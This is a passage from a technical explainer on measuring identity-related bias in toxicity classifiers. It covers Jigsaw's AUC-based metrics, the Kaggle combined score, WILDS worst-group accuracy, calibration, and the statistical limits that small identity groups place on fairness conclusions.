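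None of the five metrics detects the fault in the fifth row, where the subgroup's scores are more spread out but centred in the same place. The AEG also does not measure the size of a shift, since it depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmless background comment scored 0.20 and every harmless subgroup comment scored 0.21, the negative AEG would be 0.5, the same as if the subgroup comments scored 0.90. A large AEG is therefore a reason to look at the scores themselves.

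### Why Jigsaw gave up pinned AUC

Before these five metrics, Jigsaw used a single metric, pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues introduced in 2018 along with the template test. Pinned AUC is the ordinary AUC calculated on a mixture of equal numbers of comments from one subgroup and from the whole dataset.

A year later, largely the same team published *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which shows that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: the background's own AUC, Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC. Each one's weight is its share of all the pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment in the mixture. When half of the comments in every group are toxic, each weight is 25%. If two-thirds of a subgroup's comments are toxic, the weight of BNSP AUC rises to 34%, and BPSN AUC, which reveals unfair flagging, gets the lowest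 weight, 17%.

To demonstrate this, they removed half of the non-toxic template sentences containing "gay" and changed nothing else. For the original version of Perspective's classifier, pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The rise came entirely from the change in weights. The classifier had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0. If the background's AUC was 0.94, the weighted average of the four AUCs is 0.87 with equal weights and 0.91 with the new ones.

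Pinned AUC still works on the template set as Dixon and colleagues built it, because half of the sentences for each term are toxic, but not on real comments, where such balance is rare.

### Testing two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues applied the five metrics to the original and retrained versions of Perspective's classifier. Their results on template sentences include these:

| Term | BPSN AUC, original | BPSN AUC, retrained | Negative AEG, original | Negative AEG, retrained |
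|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

BPSN AUC for "homosexual" more than doubled. Subgroup AUC had little room to improve because it was already 0.98 for the original classifier. That classifier could separate toxic from non-toxic sentences containing "homosexual", but it scored both kinds too high.

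The AEG columns show that much of the bias remained. In the retrained version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" now scored below most toxic sentences, but it still scored above a harmless sentence without the word 95% of the time. For "bisexual" and "black", the shift in scores grew after retraining.

The retrained version did better for most identities on real comments of under 100 characters, but little changed across real comments of all lengths. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides from Jigsaw, Vasserman sums up the template results as "real improvement" and those on real comments as "mixed".

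Much of the difference comes from how Jigsaw retrained the classifier. Identity words were linked to toxicity in its training data, most strongly in short comments, so Jigsaw added harmless text from Wikipedia articles to weaken that link. According to Vasserman, the original experiment added 4,620 examples to a training set of 127,820. The template sentences are also short and contain identity words, so they test for the same fault that the new data was meant to fix. Success on them shows that Jigsaw fixed this fault for particular words, but it is weak evidence about longer comments, which contain much more text that could cause errors.

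A model can score well on templates and still be biased on real comments. "Black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 on the templates even before retraining, yet in the real data, comments mentioning Black people showed some of the strongest bias towards toxicity. Jigsaw had added no harmless training examples for this group, and the group's results on short real comments did not improve.

Errors in the crowd workers' labels could hide a small improvement on the real comments. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because crowd workers also labelled the short comments, where the improvement appeared.

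### The Kaggle competition's combined score

Borkan and colleagues warned that a single number is likely to hide important differences, but a contest needs one to rank its entrants. More than 3,000 teams competed on a score that combines the overall AUC with the three AUCs for each identity. The grading code in OpenAI's mlebench, which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, and *MAFIA* (2024), a paper on reducing bias in language models, give the same formula:

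*Score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(Subgroup) + 0.25 × M(BPSN) + 0.25 × M(BNSP)*

*M* is a power mean, a kind of average that here gives extra weight to low values. For *N* identities with AUCs *m₁* to *m_N*,

*M = ((m₁ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ) / N)^(1/p), with p = −5*

The competition scored only identities with more than 500 test examples, according to a copy of its data description in *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a student assignment. The nine identities in the grading code are male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, White, and psychiatric or mental illness.

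Raising each AUC to the power of −5 makes small values count heavily, so 0.95 becomes 1.3 while 0.50 becomes 32. Each of the following invented sets of nine AUCs has a plain average of 0.90.

| AUCs for nine identities | Plain average | Power mean | Loss in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine at 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 | none |
| Eight at 0.92, one at 0.74 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.004 |
| Eight at 0.95, one at 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.734 | 0.042 |

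The score drops sharply if a classifier does no better than guessing on one identity, but only slightly if its result there is merely weak. In the second row, an entrant could make up the loss by raising the overall AUC by 0.016. The plain average, which *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) reports for each of the three AUCs, would be the same in each row.

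A classifier can have a low combined score without treating groups unequally. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses this kind of score to test whether compressing language models makes them less fair. After one type of compression, the identity-based part of Gemma-7B-Instruct's score fell from 0.487 to 0.412, and its final score fell from 0.490 to 0.417. If the paper used the Kaggle weights, the overall AUC fell from about 0.50 to about 0.43. That would mean the model was no better than guessing on comments in general even before compression, and that compression reduced the overall AUC by about as much as the identity-based part. This looks like a general failure to recognise toxicity, with little sign of a change in fairness.

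Results from mlebench need separate treatment because its code rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs. Each AUC then depends only on which side of 0.5 each prediction falls. A classifier that ranked all comments perfectly but scored them all below 0.5 would get an AUC of 0.5 instead of 1.

### Worst-group accuracy

*WILDS* replaced the combined score with worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across its 16 groups. For comments that mention a given identity, accuracy on the toxic ones is the true positive rate, and accuracy on the non-toxic ones is the true negative rate.

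*WILDS* made the change after discussions with the creators of the original metrics, and gives two reasons for it. The first is simplicity. A worst-group accuracy of 57% means that the classifier is wrong about 43% of the comments in some group, which readers can understand without knowing what a power mean is. The second is that Subgroup AUC can mislead, because it assumes that a classifier could use a different threshold for each identity. For example, the original Perspective classifier had an almost perfect Subgroup AUC for "homosexual" but would have flagged a great many harmless sentences.

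The second reason is a better argument against Subgroup AUC than against the Kaggle score, which includes BPSN and BNSP AUC because they show when one threshold won't suit every identity group. The Kaggle formula has no pinned AUC term, although *WILDS* describes the score as including one.

Worst-group accuracy also prevents good results for some groups from offsetting a bad result for another. The ordinarily trained model in *WILDS* correctly classified 92.2% of all test comments but only 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions.

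*WILDS* acknowledges that the metric has the drawback of treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which that example also illustrates. Researchers built the corpus largely out of concern about harmless comments that classifiers wrongly flag, yet the group that determines this model's score consists of toxic comments it missed.

The problem is clearer in a model that *WILDS* trained to balance errors on toxic and non-toxic comments. Its lowest average accuracy was 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians, just below the 72.2% for harmless comments that mention Black people. The sizes of the test groups turn these percentages into numbers of comments:

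| Out of 1,000 test comments that mention | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 29 | 67 |
| Black people | 64 | 190 |

A model that made both kinds of error far more often on comments about Black people would therefore be scored on comments about Christians. It could wrongly flag another 2% of harmless comments about Black people without changing the reported score. *WILDS* suggests that a site could weight the two kinds of error differently or change the threshold.

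A more basic objection to every metric that compares error rates between groups is that, even without the label errors described earlier, comments about some groups may be harder to judge. Even the best possible classifier would then make more mistakes on those comments. *WILDS* accepts that equal error rates need not mean equal treatment, and the same argument implies that a classifier could treat groups equally and still have different error rates on them.

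### Error gaps at a fixed threshold

Someone who runs a comment section may care less about the worst group than about whether comments about one group suffer more errors than others. Two differences answer this directly:

*False positive gap = subgroup's false positive rate − background's false positive rate*

*False negative gap = subgroup's false negative rate − background's false negative rate*

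When both gaps are zero, the classifier satisfies equalised odds, a widely used definition of fairness. The gaps depend on the threshold, as the 13 comments from the first example show.

| Threshold | False positives, subgroup | False positives, background | False negatives, subgroup | False negatives, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
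| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The false positive gap is 50 percentage points at the first two thresholds and zero at the third, 0.75. At 0.75, the classifier flags every toxic comment about the group but misses two of the three toxic background comments, so it still treats comments about the group more strictly. A report that gave only the false positive gap at this threshold would make the classifier look fair. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the other gap and the rates behind both gaps.

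### Calibration within each group

None of these metrics tests whether a score is accurate as a probability. If a classifier gives 100 comments a score of 0.6, about 60 of them should be toxic. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from this ideal. It sorts comments into bins by score and averages the differences:

*ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share of toxic comments in bin b|*

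Here *n_b* is the number of comments in bin *b*, and *n* is the number in all bins. Calculating ECE separately for each identity shows whether the same score is less reliable for some groups. If only 40 of 100 comments about Muslims with a score of 0.6 are toxic, the score overstates the risk by 20 percentage points. ECE does not show the direction of an error, so it would be the same if 80 were toxic. A table of each group's average score and toxic share would distinguish the two cases.

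A classifier can be well calibrated and still extremely biased. The imaginary classifier described earlier, whose only input is whether a comment mentions gay people, would give 0.28 to every comment that does and about 0.08 to every other comment. These scores match the toxic share in each group, so its ECE is zero for both. But every harmless comment that mentions gay people scores above every toxic comment that doesn't, so its BPSN AUC is zero, the worst possible value.

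### How two metrics can rank two classifiers oppositely

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two classifiers, P and Q, which give these scores to the same 12 invented comments.

| Comments | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, mention the group | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.90 |
| Toxic, mention the group | 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
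| Toxic, background | 0.43, 0.46, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |

The table below takes only this one identity into account, and its error rates use a threshold of 0.5.

| Metric for the group | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 | P |
| BPSN AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 | P |
| False positive rate | 0% | 25% | P |
| False negative rate | 75% | 0% | Q |
| Worst-group accuracy | 25% | 75% | Q |
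| ECE, two bins split at 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | P, narrowly |

P ranks the comments perfectly, but most of its scores for toxic comments are just below 0.5. Lowering its threshold to 0.41 would raise its worst-group accuracy from 25% to 100%. No threshold could raise Q's above 75%, because Q gives its highest score to a harmless comment. *If you're presenting a classifier that detects misalignment*, a LessWrong post about a different kind of classifier, points out that a better classifier can have a lower accuracy just because someone set its threshold badly.

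P is therefore the better choice for anyone who can adjust the threshold, and Q for anyone who has to use 0.5 and wants to limit both kinds of error. The choice of threshold also affects published comparisons of training methods. In *WILDS*, giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. Such training tends to raise toxicity scores overall, so lowering the ordinary model's threshold might have achieved some of the same gain.

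### Matching the metric to the use

A site that removes comments automatically should measure false positive and false negative rates for each group at the threshold it will use. If it removes only comments that score above 0.9, results at 0.5 are little help in predicting whose comments it will remove. BPSN AUC is useful earlier, for choosing a classifier before setting a threshold. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) prefers it to Subgroup AUC because the study aimed to reduce false positives for particular identities.

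When moderators read the highest-scoring comments first, the order of the scores matters more than any threshold. If they had time for only five of the 13 comments in the first example, they would read four toxic comments and one harmless comment about the group. The toxic background comment at 0.40 would be seventh in the queue, behind two harmless comments about the group. BPSN AUC measures this kind of misordering, and the negative AEG measures whether harmless comments about a group tend to come before other harmless ones. Both metrics weight the bottom of the queue as heavily as the top, so a site whose moderators read only the top 2% should also count how many harmless comments about each group appear in that 2%.

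Sites may instead let the classifier decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to moderators. This relies on the scores being well calibrated for every group. *WILDS* cites research in which letting a classifier abstain when unsure worsened its performance on some minority groups. Calibration within each group also matters when a site shows the score to users as a probability.

Worst-group accuracy is convenient for comparing training methods because many papers already report it on the same test comments. Researchers can also publish all 16 accuracies so that readers can see whether a method reduced false positives or only missed fewer toxic comments. They can use the same rule to choose each method's threshold on the validation set. Otherwise, a method can outperform others merely because its scores happen to suit a threshold of 0.5.

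## How group size limits what can be concluded

Whichever metric a study uses, a group's score depends partly on which comments are in the test set. Another batch of comments about Muslims from the same news sites would give a slightly different accuracy, and scores for smaller groups can vary more by chance. A 95% confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. If researchers repeated a test many times with new comments and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the classifier's true accuracy on comments of that kind.

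### How precise a group's accuracy is

For an accuracy *p* on *n* comments, the usual 95% interval is

*p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance error. *WILDS* lists the number of test comments in each of its 16 groups, and the accuracy in each group of a model trained to balance errors on toxic and non-toxic comments. These counts and accuracies give the margins below, in percentage points either side of each accuracy.

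| Comments that mention | Non-toxic | Margin | Toxic | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 0.6 | 2,203 | 1.8 |
| Female | 14,179 | 0.5 | 2,270 | 1.8 |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1.5 | 1,216 | 2.5 |
| Christian | 12,101 | 0.5 | 1,260 | 2.5 |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1.1 | 1,627 | 2.2 |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 1.2 | 520 | 3.9 |
| Black | 3,335 | 1.5 | 1,537 | 2.0 |
| White | 5,723 | 1.1 | 2,246 | 1.7 |

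The smallest group is the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions. The model's accuracy there was 72.0%, with an interval from 68.1% to 75.9%. In the largest group, the 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women, accuracy was 90.0%, with an interval from 89.5% to 90.5%.

The model's lowest accuracy was 69.2%, on toxic comments that mention Christians. That is 2.8 points below its accuracy on toxic comments that mention other religions, but the margin of error for the difference is about 4.6 points. Even groups of this size are therefore too small to establish which of the two the model handles worse.

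Many studies use much smaller groups. At an accuracy of 80%, the margins are:

| Comments in the group | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 |

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many comments. Comparing two groups combines the uncertainty of both, so two groups of 100 comments would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The formula fails for very small groups. If a classifier is right about all ten comments in a group, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 72% to 100%.

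A fairness test can easily miss a real gap when the affected group is small. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test for unfairness detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 95% of runs when the affected group had 120 members, but in only about 9% when it had five. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group can be too small for any result to be conclusive, however extreme. For example, a classifier that gets 30% of all comments wrong will get both comments in a group of two wrong 9% of the time by chance. Even a 100% error rate in that group would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

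Results close to a pass mark can also change with a model's numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models under different settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval included the pass mark, six changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

### Why BNSP AUC depends on a few toxic comments

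BNSP AUC compares toxic comments about a group with non-toxic background comments, so having few toxic comments about the group limits its precision even when the number of pairs is large. A test set with 14 such comments and 18,000 background comments yields about a quarter of a million pairs, but every pair includes one of the same 14 comments. If two of them are unusually hard to recognise as toxic, the classifier ranks thousands of pairs incorrectly.

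A standard approximation for the error of an AUC, the Hanley–McNeil formula, makes this precise. When the background is much larger than the group, it reduces to

*standard error ≈ A × √((1 − A) / ((1 + A) × m))*

where *A* is the AUC and *m* is the number of toxic comments in the group. The size of the background has dropped out. For an AUC of 0.95, the 95% margin is about 0.08 with 14 toxic comments, 0.04 with 50 and 0.01 with 520. A group of 100 comments, 14 of them toxic, could thus score 0.95 when its true value was 0.88.

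BPSN AUC depends in the same way on the group's non-toxic comments. These usually outnumber the toxic ones several times over, so BPSN AUC is usually more precise than BNSP AUC. Subgroup AUC needs enough toxic and non-toxic comments from the group.

### The lowest of many scores is too low

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of 16 scores, and that score tends to come from a group that is difficult to classify and whose score was also lowered by sampling error. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 75% on each of 16 independent groups, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, as it would with about 470 comments per group. The lowest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard errors below the mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is about 71.5%, which would suggest a weak group even though the true accuracy is the same for all of them.

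| Groups, all with a true accuracy of 75% | Expected lowest score, standard error 2 points | Expected lowest score, standard error 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 69.3% |
| 16 | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| 72 | 70.2% | 65.5% |

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which introduces a set of image benchmarks, also argues that adding groups lowers the expected worst-group accuracy, especially when the groups are small. It warns that worst-group accuracy may then be a poor guide to a method's overall fairness.

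In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, worst-group accuracy fell by about 6 points on average when the test went from 16 groups to 72, but chance alone could produce a fall of that size. Suppose true accuracy is 75% in every group, the 16 original groups have standard errors of 2 points, and the 56 added pairs of identities have about 120 comments each, for a standard error of 4 points. The expected lowest score would then fall from 71.5% to about 66%. The effect of chance is probably smaller in practice, because the groups share comments and their errors are therefore partly correlated.

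The bias nearly disappears when a classifier truly does much worse on one group than on the rest, since that group will almost always have the lowest score. A milder version of the bias appears in the results for the ordinarily trained model in *WILDS*. Its accuracy on its weakest group was 57.4%, but its worst-group accuracy, averaged over five training runs, was 56.0%, probably because a different group came last in some runs.

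Other summaries of the differences between groups have the same flaw. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst group, and found that all six overstate disparity. In the example with 16 equal groups, the expected gap between best and worst is 7 points. For the variance of the scores they derive the exact excess:

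*expected variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + average squared standard error*

Subtracting the last term removes the bias. Bootstrapping, in which researchers resample the test data many times and recalculate the score, does not, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. In the example, the average worst-group accuracy over bootstrap samples would be about 70%, even further from the truth than the original 71.5%. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise twice. On census data, uncorrected measures indicated significant disparities between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

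The correction applies to the variance. For worst-group accuracy, a researcher can find the lowest-scoring group on the validation set and report that group's accuracy on the test set. The researcher may pick the wrong group, but choosing it for its low validation score doesn't bias its test score.

### Why calibration error is too high in small groups

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed toxicity rates across bins, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a bin holds four comments that each score 0.37, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average of 1.48 toxic comments in such a bin. The actual count must be a whole number, so the bin adds to the ECE even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

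For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the average absolute error in each bin is about 0.8 standard errors, which gives

*expected ECE ≈ (0.8 / n) × Σ √(n_b × p_b × (1 − p_b))*

where *n* is the number of comments in the group, and *n_b* and *p_b* are the number of comments and average score in bin *b*. Take an invented group of 80 comments, sorted into 15 bins of equal width:

| Score | Comments | Expected toxic comments | Average absolute error, in comments |
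|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 40 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.17 | 8 | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.23 | 6 | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.37 | 4 | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.63 | 3 | 1.89 | 0.65 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 2.49 | 0.58 |

The other seven bins are empty. The last column, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the approximation, adds up to 6.2 comments out of 80, which gives an expected ECE of 0.078. A background set with the same mix of scores but 8,000 comments would have an expected ECE of about 0.008. A study would report a calibration gap of 0.07 between the two, although the scores are perfectly calibrated in both. If the 80 scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the group's expected ECE would be higher, about 0.14.

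Several papers have established this bias. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) traces it to the absolute value, notes that the bias can differ between models, and proposes subtracting an estimate of it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated models with known calibration and found that the bias grows as the true error shrinks, so it is largest for the best-calibrated models. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that ECE with 15 bins is strongly biased for small samples, and argues that a fairness metric should have the same expected value regardless of sample size.

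*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared a test set of images of light skin with a smaller random sample from the same set, cut down to the number of images of dark skin. Most calibration metrics differed significantly between the two, even though both came from the same group. The differences disappeared when the sets were the same size.

That experiment also suggests a simple check, which is to see whether the group's ECE lies outside the range of ECEs from many random samples of 80 background comments. This loses some precision because each sample leaves out most of the background. *V-ECE* (2026) describes an alternative that learns a correction to the scores on some comments and measures how much it helps on others. A badly learned correction can only lower that estimate, so in a small group the method is more likely to miss miscalibration than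 to falsely detect it.

### Comments on the same article

All these formulas treat comments as independent, but comments on the same article tend to share a subject and vocabulary, and often a dispute. If a classifier misclassifies comments that repeat a phrase from the headline, it may make the same mistake 20 times. Replies make the problem worse. One sample of articles that Yue drew from the corpus has 62,943 comments in 13,665 reply threads, an average of 4.6 per thread.

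Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

*effective size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of comments per article and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same article. Suppose a test set has 500 comments about Muslims, ten on each of 50 articles, and *r* is 0.1. The effective sample size is 263, and at 80% accuracy the margin of error grows from 3.5 points to 4.8. This value of *r* is a guess, but researchers can estimate it from any model's predictions. The margin may grow most for rare identities, such as Buddhists, because a handful of articles could supply most of the comments about them.

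A minimum group size that counts records can hide the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* compares two groups of hospital records with 43 and 31 readmissions, enough to pass its minimum, but those readmissions involved only 38 and 24 patients.

Articles also matter when researchers split the data. Suppose they randomly assign 80% of comments to the training set. If a test comment's article has three other comments, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is in the training set. The model may learn, for example, that a certain bishop's name goes with insults on that article. This raises its test score, which then overstates how well the model would do on new articles. *WILDS* and the original Kaggle files avoid this by putting all of an article's comments in the same split.

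### Minimum sizes and the identities they remove

Researchers often exclude small groups. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) excludes groups with fewer than 50 test comments and does not report BNSP AUC for groups with fewer than 50 toxic test comments. Other evaluations on the dataset use different cutoffs.

| Test | Groups it keeps | Identities with a score |
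|---|---|---|
| Surana | at least 50 test comments | eight |
| Borkan and colleagues | more than 100 comments of under 100 characters | include atheist, Asian and Latino |
| Kaggle competition | more than 500 test comments | nine |
| *WILDS* | at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments | eight, two of them merged |
| Rolf and colleagues | the four largest groups | female, male, Christian, Muslim |

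Audits of other datasets also set minimum group sizes. *Same Model, Different People* requires 100 records for selection rates. For error rates, it also requires at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases, which is useful for Civil Comments because a group of 100 comments may have only a dozen toxic ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) also set a minimum of 100, which left a table of combined groups in census data mostly empty.

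A minimum applies to the number of comments in a particular test set, so an identity can meet it in one study and miss it in another. Surana names Hindu and atheist among the excluded groups, but Borkan and colleagues, who had far more comments, report results for atheists. None of the other four tests in the table gives a separate score for Hindu, Buddhist, transgender, bisexual, Asian, Latino, physical disability or intellectual disability.

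Raising the minimum group size makes accuracy estimates more precise but excludes more identities. With a minimum of 50 comments, a group's measured accuracy can be off by 11 points in either direction, while a minimum of 500 excludes most of the 24 identities. Publishing an interval around each group's accuracy shows the uncertainty without requiring a minimum, so readers can decide which groups are too small for their purpose.

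### What a missing group means

A group may be missing from a table of unfair results because researchers tested it precisely and found no gap, because they tested it on too few comments to tell, or because they never tested it. Only the first reason is evidence of fair treatment. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 30 harmless comments about Hindus may still wrongly flag others. If it wrongly flagged 9% of such comments, it would get all 30 right about 6% of the time.

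Good overall results don't make up for having too little data on a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails on 15% of a subgroup's cases, three times the permitted rate, and on 2% of all other cases. If the subgroup makes up 1% of cases, an overall audit of 400 cases would pass the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 would almost always pass it. The larger audit makes the overall result more certain, but that result still doesn't show how the system performs on the subgroup.

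In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) detected no variation in false negative rates between groups of hospital patients, but concluded that their samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups unresolved and looking for other kinds of evidence, such as how the system works and which features it uses. For a toxicity classifier, some of this evidence could come from template sentences about Hindus.

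A model may perform worst on small groups because its training data contains few examples of them. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving these groups out of the analysis could marginalise them further.

### Larger test sets and repeated training

The most direct way to reduce the margins of error is to use more test comments. *WILDS* tripled the test set, which cuts every margin by about 42% but leaves a training set about a third smaller than the original.

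Cross-validation lets researchers use every comment for both training and testing. They divide the articles into five parts and train five models, testing each on the part it has not seen. The training file has 2,499 comments that mention transgender people. If a classifier were 80% accurate on these comments, testing on a tenth of them would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and cross-validation would reduce it to 1.6. Training takes five times as long, and the result describes the training method rather than the single model a site might install.

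New comments with identity labels would help more, especially if researchers chose them for the rare groups. In the example from *Conformance as a Distribution*, judging the 1% subgroup reliably takes 31,200 randomly chosen cases, of which only 312 belong to the subgroup. Finding those 312 directly would save nearly all the effort. However, an oversampled group may consist mainly of comments that are easy to find, a problem that already affects the identity-labelled comments.

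Accuracy also varies between models trained in the same way, because training uses random numbers set by a seed. For non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people, the *WILDS* model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across five seeds, more than four times the standard error from the choice of test comments. Averaging over five seeds reduces the standard error from the seed to about 1.6 points. *WILDS* uses five seeds for Civil Comments, rather than the three it uses for most of its datasets, because accuracy on the small groups varies so much.

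*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that a model can be very stable across training runs while its measured accuracy is unreliable because the test set is small. A standard deviation over seeds therefore can't replace a 95% interval.

### Merging groups or keeping only the largest

Merging identities gives larger groups but can hide a high error rate for one identity. Averaging scores across groups can hide it too. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) calculates each metric for 13 identities and reports the plain average. If every score had a standard error of 4 points and the groups were independent, the average would have a standard error of only 1.1 points. But the average would change little even if the classifier became much worse for one identity.

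Rolf and colleagues kept only four groups, which suited their question of whether adding training comments from other groups can make a classifier worse for a given group. They began with all the training comments for one identity, added random comments from the rest of the data, and measured the AUC for that identity. They repeated this five times for each of several small language models. The AUC sometimes fell as they added data, and for comments about women and Muslims, it could fall further when the model had more layers. Effects this small would be indistinguishable from noise in a group with 100 test comments.

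These four groups are a poor selection for judging whether a classifier is fair, though. In the *WILDS* results, accuracy on non-toxic comments was lowest for those that mention Black, white or LGBTQ people, and the four-group study leaves out all three groups. Size doesn't fully explain the choice. The study calls its groups the four largest, but the *WILDS* test set has more comments that mention white people (7,969) than Muslims (6,982).

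### Better statistics on the same comments

To account for similarity among comments on the same article, researchers can bootstrap whole articles instead of single comments. If an article is drawn twice in a resample, all its comments count twice, so the confidence interval reflects that similarity. Yue also kept articles whole when drawing some samples of the corpus, adding them in random order until the sample was large enough. Bootstrapping by article requires article identifiers, which some versions of the corpus lack, and it becomes unreliable when only a few articles discuss a group.

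A study that reports many confidence intervals also has to account for how many it reports. With 16 independent groups, there is a 56% chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value. A simple correction makes each interval about 50% wider. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows how to use the bootstrap to get guarantees that hold for many groups at once. It notes that a single margin for all groups would have to be wide enough for the smallest group, making it too wide to be useful for the others.

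When the aim is to compare two classifiers, pairing their predictions is cheap and often very effective. Suppose that on the 520 toxic comments about other religions, classifier A is right and B wrong about 40 comments, and B is right and A wrong about 20. They agree on the rest. A is ahead by 3.8 points. If their accuracies are around 70% and a researcher treats the two results as separate samples, the margin is about 5.6 points and the lead could be chance. The paired margin depends on the 60 disagreements:

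*1.96 × √(60 − 20² / 520) / 520 = 2.9 points*

The lead is then statistically significant. A paired comparison requires both models' predictions for every comment, so researchers can't make one from published accuracies alone. It also compares only two trained models, so researchers would still need to train each method with several random seeds to show that one method is better than the other.

### Sharing information between groups

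If a classifier wrongly flags many comments about Jews, Muslims and Christians, it probably does the same to comments about Hindus. Some statistical methods use such patterns to improve the estimate for a small group. One of them, empirical Bayes, combines a prediction based on other groups with the group's own score:

*estimate = w × prediction + (1 − w) × own score, with w = s² / (s² + a²)*

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's own score, and *a* is how far true scores typically lie from the predictions. Suppose a group scores 60%, the prediction is 75%, and *a* is 5 points. With a standard error of 5 points, the estimate is 67.5%, halfway between the score and the prediction. A larger group with a standard error of 1 point would have an estimate of 60.6%, close to its own score, because that score is more precise.

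Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this method on language models' accuracy on different topics. They took small samples from large question sets 1,000 times and compared the estimates with results on the full sets. On multiple-choice questions, the method's average squared error was 30% lower than that of scores calculated from each group's sample alone. Its 95% intervals were 20% narrower on average but less reliable, since most contained the true value at least 90% of the time, not 95%. On one collection of tasks with mostly large groups, the method did slightly worse than the single-group scores when models had to write out their answers.

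Herlihy and colleagues used a regression that predicts each group's result from characteristics such as age and race, but allows a group to differ from the pattern. They tested it on samples of 5,000 hospital admissions in 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 admissions. Its estimates were much more accurate than scores calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower without being less reliable. A rival method produced even narrower intervals, but they failed to include the true value far too often.

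Results from other tests of the same model can also improve group estimates. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's error for groups in 50 US states and territories, using results from the other places to improve each estimate. The typical estimation error was half that of separate scores, although two of the 50 estimates got worse. On speech recognition, estimation errors were 2 to 3.5 times smaller. Their main method assumes that groups don't overlap, but they note that it can be extended to overlapping groups, as Civil Comments would require.

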